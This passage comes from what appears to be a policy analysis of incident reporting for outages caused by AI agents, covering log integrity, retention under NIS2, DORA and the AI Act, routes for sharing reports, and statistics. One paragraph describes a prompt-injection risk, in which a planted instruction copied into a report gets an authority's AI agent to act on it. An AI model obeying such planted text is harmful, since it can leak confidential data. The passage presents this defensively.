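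A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the system stored the hash, but not that the record was true. In the sample report, the log named the engineer from the start because the agent was using the engineer's account, so hashing would have preserved the error. Hashing also can't recover an event that nobody recorded. A provider could lose the record, leaving a hash with no record to check. Numbering the events in sequence would at least reveal that one was missing.

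The paper does not test cost or performance. For most outages, giving each agent its own identity would probably improve reports more than a blockchain would, and it is much simpler. Tamper-evident records are more useful when the operator and its customers disagree about who did what, or when the agent itself could have changed the log.

### Log retention, trade secrets and attacks on the reports

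Operators need to keep logs of smaller outages as well as reportable ones. Under the six-month recurrence rules in NIS2 and DORA, an outage in September may become reportable because of one in March. If the operator then has a month to write its final report, it needs the March log for at least seven months. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only to high-risk systems, and it would be slightly too short even if it covered the agent.

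Authorities also need a retention period. According to the 2024 DHS document, CISA keeps the data from its form for three years and its own analyses for five, or longer if it still needs them. That is long enough to compare several versions of the same agent, if the reports identify which version was involved.

Operators will worry about trade secrets, since an agent's instructions may describe how a company's systems work. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separating the evidence a company must preserve from the information it must disclose. They also favour fixed categories over free text, because a written description is more likely to reveal something confidential. But categories can also identify a company. If a published table showed one outage involving a particular agent at a payment company in Luxembourg, competitors could probably work out which company it was. Authorities could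 merge such small groups before publication, though the published data would lose some detail.

Legal protection for reports of accidents is also uncertain. The CISA form includes a question on whether a critical infrastructure operator's voluntary report qualifies for the federal programme that protects such information from disclosure. In the DHS document, the programme's conditions refer to attacks, "other similar conduct" and related operational problems. An operator whose AI agent caused an outage by accident couldn't be sure its report qualified.

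Attackers could also target the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident at a company just to force it to put confidential information into a report. Someone could also submit false reports and combine them with published totals to infer what a competitor had reported. Companies and authorities that use AI agents to write or analyse reports also risk having those agents follow planted instructions. For example, an operator might copy such an instruction into its report as evidence, and the authority's agent might then follow it. The authority should therefore run its agent without the ability to send information out.

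Some items on the paper's list should never go into a report. One example is the authentication tokens an agent used, which help investigators trace its actions. A token that still works is effectively a password, so the operator should report a reference number instead of the token itself.

### Where a report goes after filing

In the EU, the two reports on the test outage can reach the same authority. Under DORA, the bank's regulator passes the details to the European Supervisory Authorities and national cybersecurity authorities. Under NIS2, the provider reports to its national response team or cybersecurity authority, which informs ENISA and other affected countries if the incident crosses borders. An official with both reports could match the bank's lost payments to the provider's deleted database.

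Neither law names an AI regulator as a recipient. NIS2 requires cybersecurity authorities to cooperate with those responsible for finance, telecoms, aviation and data protection, among others, and with authorities under other "sector-specific" EU laws. The AI Act applies across sectors, so it does not clearly qualify. NIS2 also limits the sharing of confidential information to what is necessary to apply NIS2, so a cautious official might conclude that this rules out sending the report to the AI Office.

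DORA is more flexible because it lets financial regulators share reports with other public authorities that are relevant under national law. A country could name its AI regulator as one of them. On the current DORA template, the bank selects which other authorities it has told. The options are the police, the response team, the data protection authority, the national cybersecurity agency and "other", which the bank would have to tick for an AI regulator.

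| From | To | Is there a legal route? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial regulator | Cybersecurity authorities and EU financial authorities | Yes, under DORA |
| Cybersecurity authority | ENISA and other affected countries | Yes, under NIS2, if the incident crosses borders |
| Either authority | AI Office or national AI regulator | No specific duty |
| Either authority | AI safety institute | No specific duty |
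| Operator | Model's developer | Only for serious incidents with high-risk systems |
| CISA | Other federal agencies | Automatic for signs of an attack, optional for the rest |

The AI Act separately provides for reports to the AI Office, but only of serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports such incidents to the AI Office rather than a national authority. The AI Office would then receive reports about both the model and the system, but not about a three-hour outage that caused no lasting damage.

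The fastest US route is for information about attacks. CISA automatically passes "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet addresses that intruders use, to certain federal agencies in real time. An agent that deletes a database by mistake leaves no such indicators. The route also depends on a 2015 information-sharing law that infrastructure associations want Congress to renew, as Geller reported. For other reports, according to the DHS document, CISA may share anything in the form with outside parties when it is relevant to the incident, and it removes personal identifiers before information leaves the federal government. So CISA could send a report on an agent's mistake to the developer or a government AI testing body, but it doesn't have to.

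Legislators could close most of these gaps by allowing authorities to forward the extra section about the agent without the rest of the report. That section is less sensitive than the full report because it leaves out the operator's customers and losses. An AI regulator mainly needs to know the product, the model and the kind of failure. A safety institute, which tests models for governments, also needs the instruction the agent received and the material it read, so that it can try to reproduce the mistake.

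The developer needs mostly the same details as the safety institute, but an operator may be reluctant to share them. Several large developers also sell cloud services, so a cloud provider might have to describe its outage to a competitor. The authority could anonymise the details before passing them on, but a developer might still recognise the customer from its own records.

International sharing is even less developed. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found particularly clear gaps in incident reporting, reviews after incidents and the exchange of risk information across borders. They argue that each party's responsibilities should match what it can control and find out. When an agent makes a mistake, the operator can remove a permission the same day and the developer can correct the model, but only an authority is likely to see reports from competing companies.

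### What authorities could do with pooled reports

With the extra fields, an authority could do more than notice that a fault keeps occurring. It could also work out who needs to fix it. Suppose that in six months it receives 12 reports of agents deleting live databases:

| What the 12 reports have in common | Likely source of the fault | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| One model version in several products | The model | The developer corrects or withdraws the version |
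| One product running on several models | The product's design or default settings | The builder changes them |
| Unrestricted rights to delete, in several products | The operators' permissions | The authority warns operators to restrict them |
| The same outdated repair guide | The material the agents read | Whoever publishes the guide corrects it |

These patterns are clues, not proof. All 12 operators might use the same model simply because it is the most popular one.

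Limiting permissions is usually the best immediate response. An operator can, within minutes, remove an agent's permission to delete live databases, and can restore it later. Withdrawing a model version takes longer and could cause outages at companies that depend on it. The replacement might also have new faults. In serious cases, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but a dozen recoverable outages would hardly justify that.

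Reports could also improve the tests that models undergo before release. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools and data as they work, so the conditions that cause an incident may never have occurred during testing. A safety institute could recreate the test outage with a copy of the database, the same instruction and the same misleading repair guide. It would need to run the scenario many times, because an agent may behave differently each time. If an agent deletes the database in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance of seeing the mistake at least once in 100 runs, and a 95% chance in 300 runs.

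The EU's yearly summaries of telecom outages are the best evidence that this kind of pooling works. For 2020, ENISA counted 170 incidents, in which users lost 841 million hours of service. System failures caused 61% of the incidents, but that category is too broad to help an engineer much. The narrower category of faulty software changes and updates was more useful. It accounted for 346 million of the lost hours, about 41%, which gave operators a specific reason to test updates more carefully. A category for agents could be just as useful, whereas "system failure" would group their mistakes with broken hardware and ordinary bugs.

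One failure can be counted several times in the next year's summary, as in DORA's figures. The total rose to about 5.1 billion lost hours, largely because three countries each reported the same EU-wide failure. When an AI agent's mistake causes an outage at a cloud provider, the provider should therefore give every affected customer the same reference number for its report, so that authorities can count the outage once.

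### Why reports alone can't give failure rates

Like NHTSA's crash data, reports about agents would lack a measure of use. ENISA's summaries have the same gap: they give the hours that faulty software changes cost, but not the share of all changes that were faulty. A regulator could draw the wrong conclusion as a result:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Live databases deleted by mistake | 9 | 3 |
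| Changes made to live systems | 9 million | 1 million |
| Mistaken deletions per million changes | 1 | 3 |

Agent B is three times as likely as Agent A to delete a database per change, but the first row makes Agent A look three times as dangerous because it doesn't account for the number of changes. A regulator that had only the reports might restrict Agent A, the safer product, and push operators towards Agent B.

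Operators would have to supply the missing figures, because a developer often can't tell which of a model's answers led to a change on a live system. Each year they could report how many changes each agent had made, counting irreversible ones separately. Collecting these figures only from operators that had suffered an outage would exaggerate the failure rate, since it would leave out those whose agents had worked well. A representative sample of operators would be enough and would cost much less than asking all of them.

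Even then, the rates could mislead. Operators may give their most capable agent the hardest repairs, so it could fail more often than an agent that only restarts servers. It would be fairer to compare agents on the same kind of task, such as database repairs, at operators that grant similar permissions, but there may be too few outages of each kind to draw firm conclusions from the difference.
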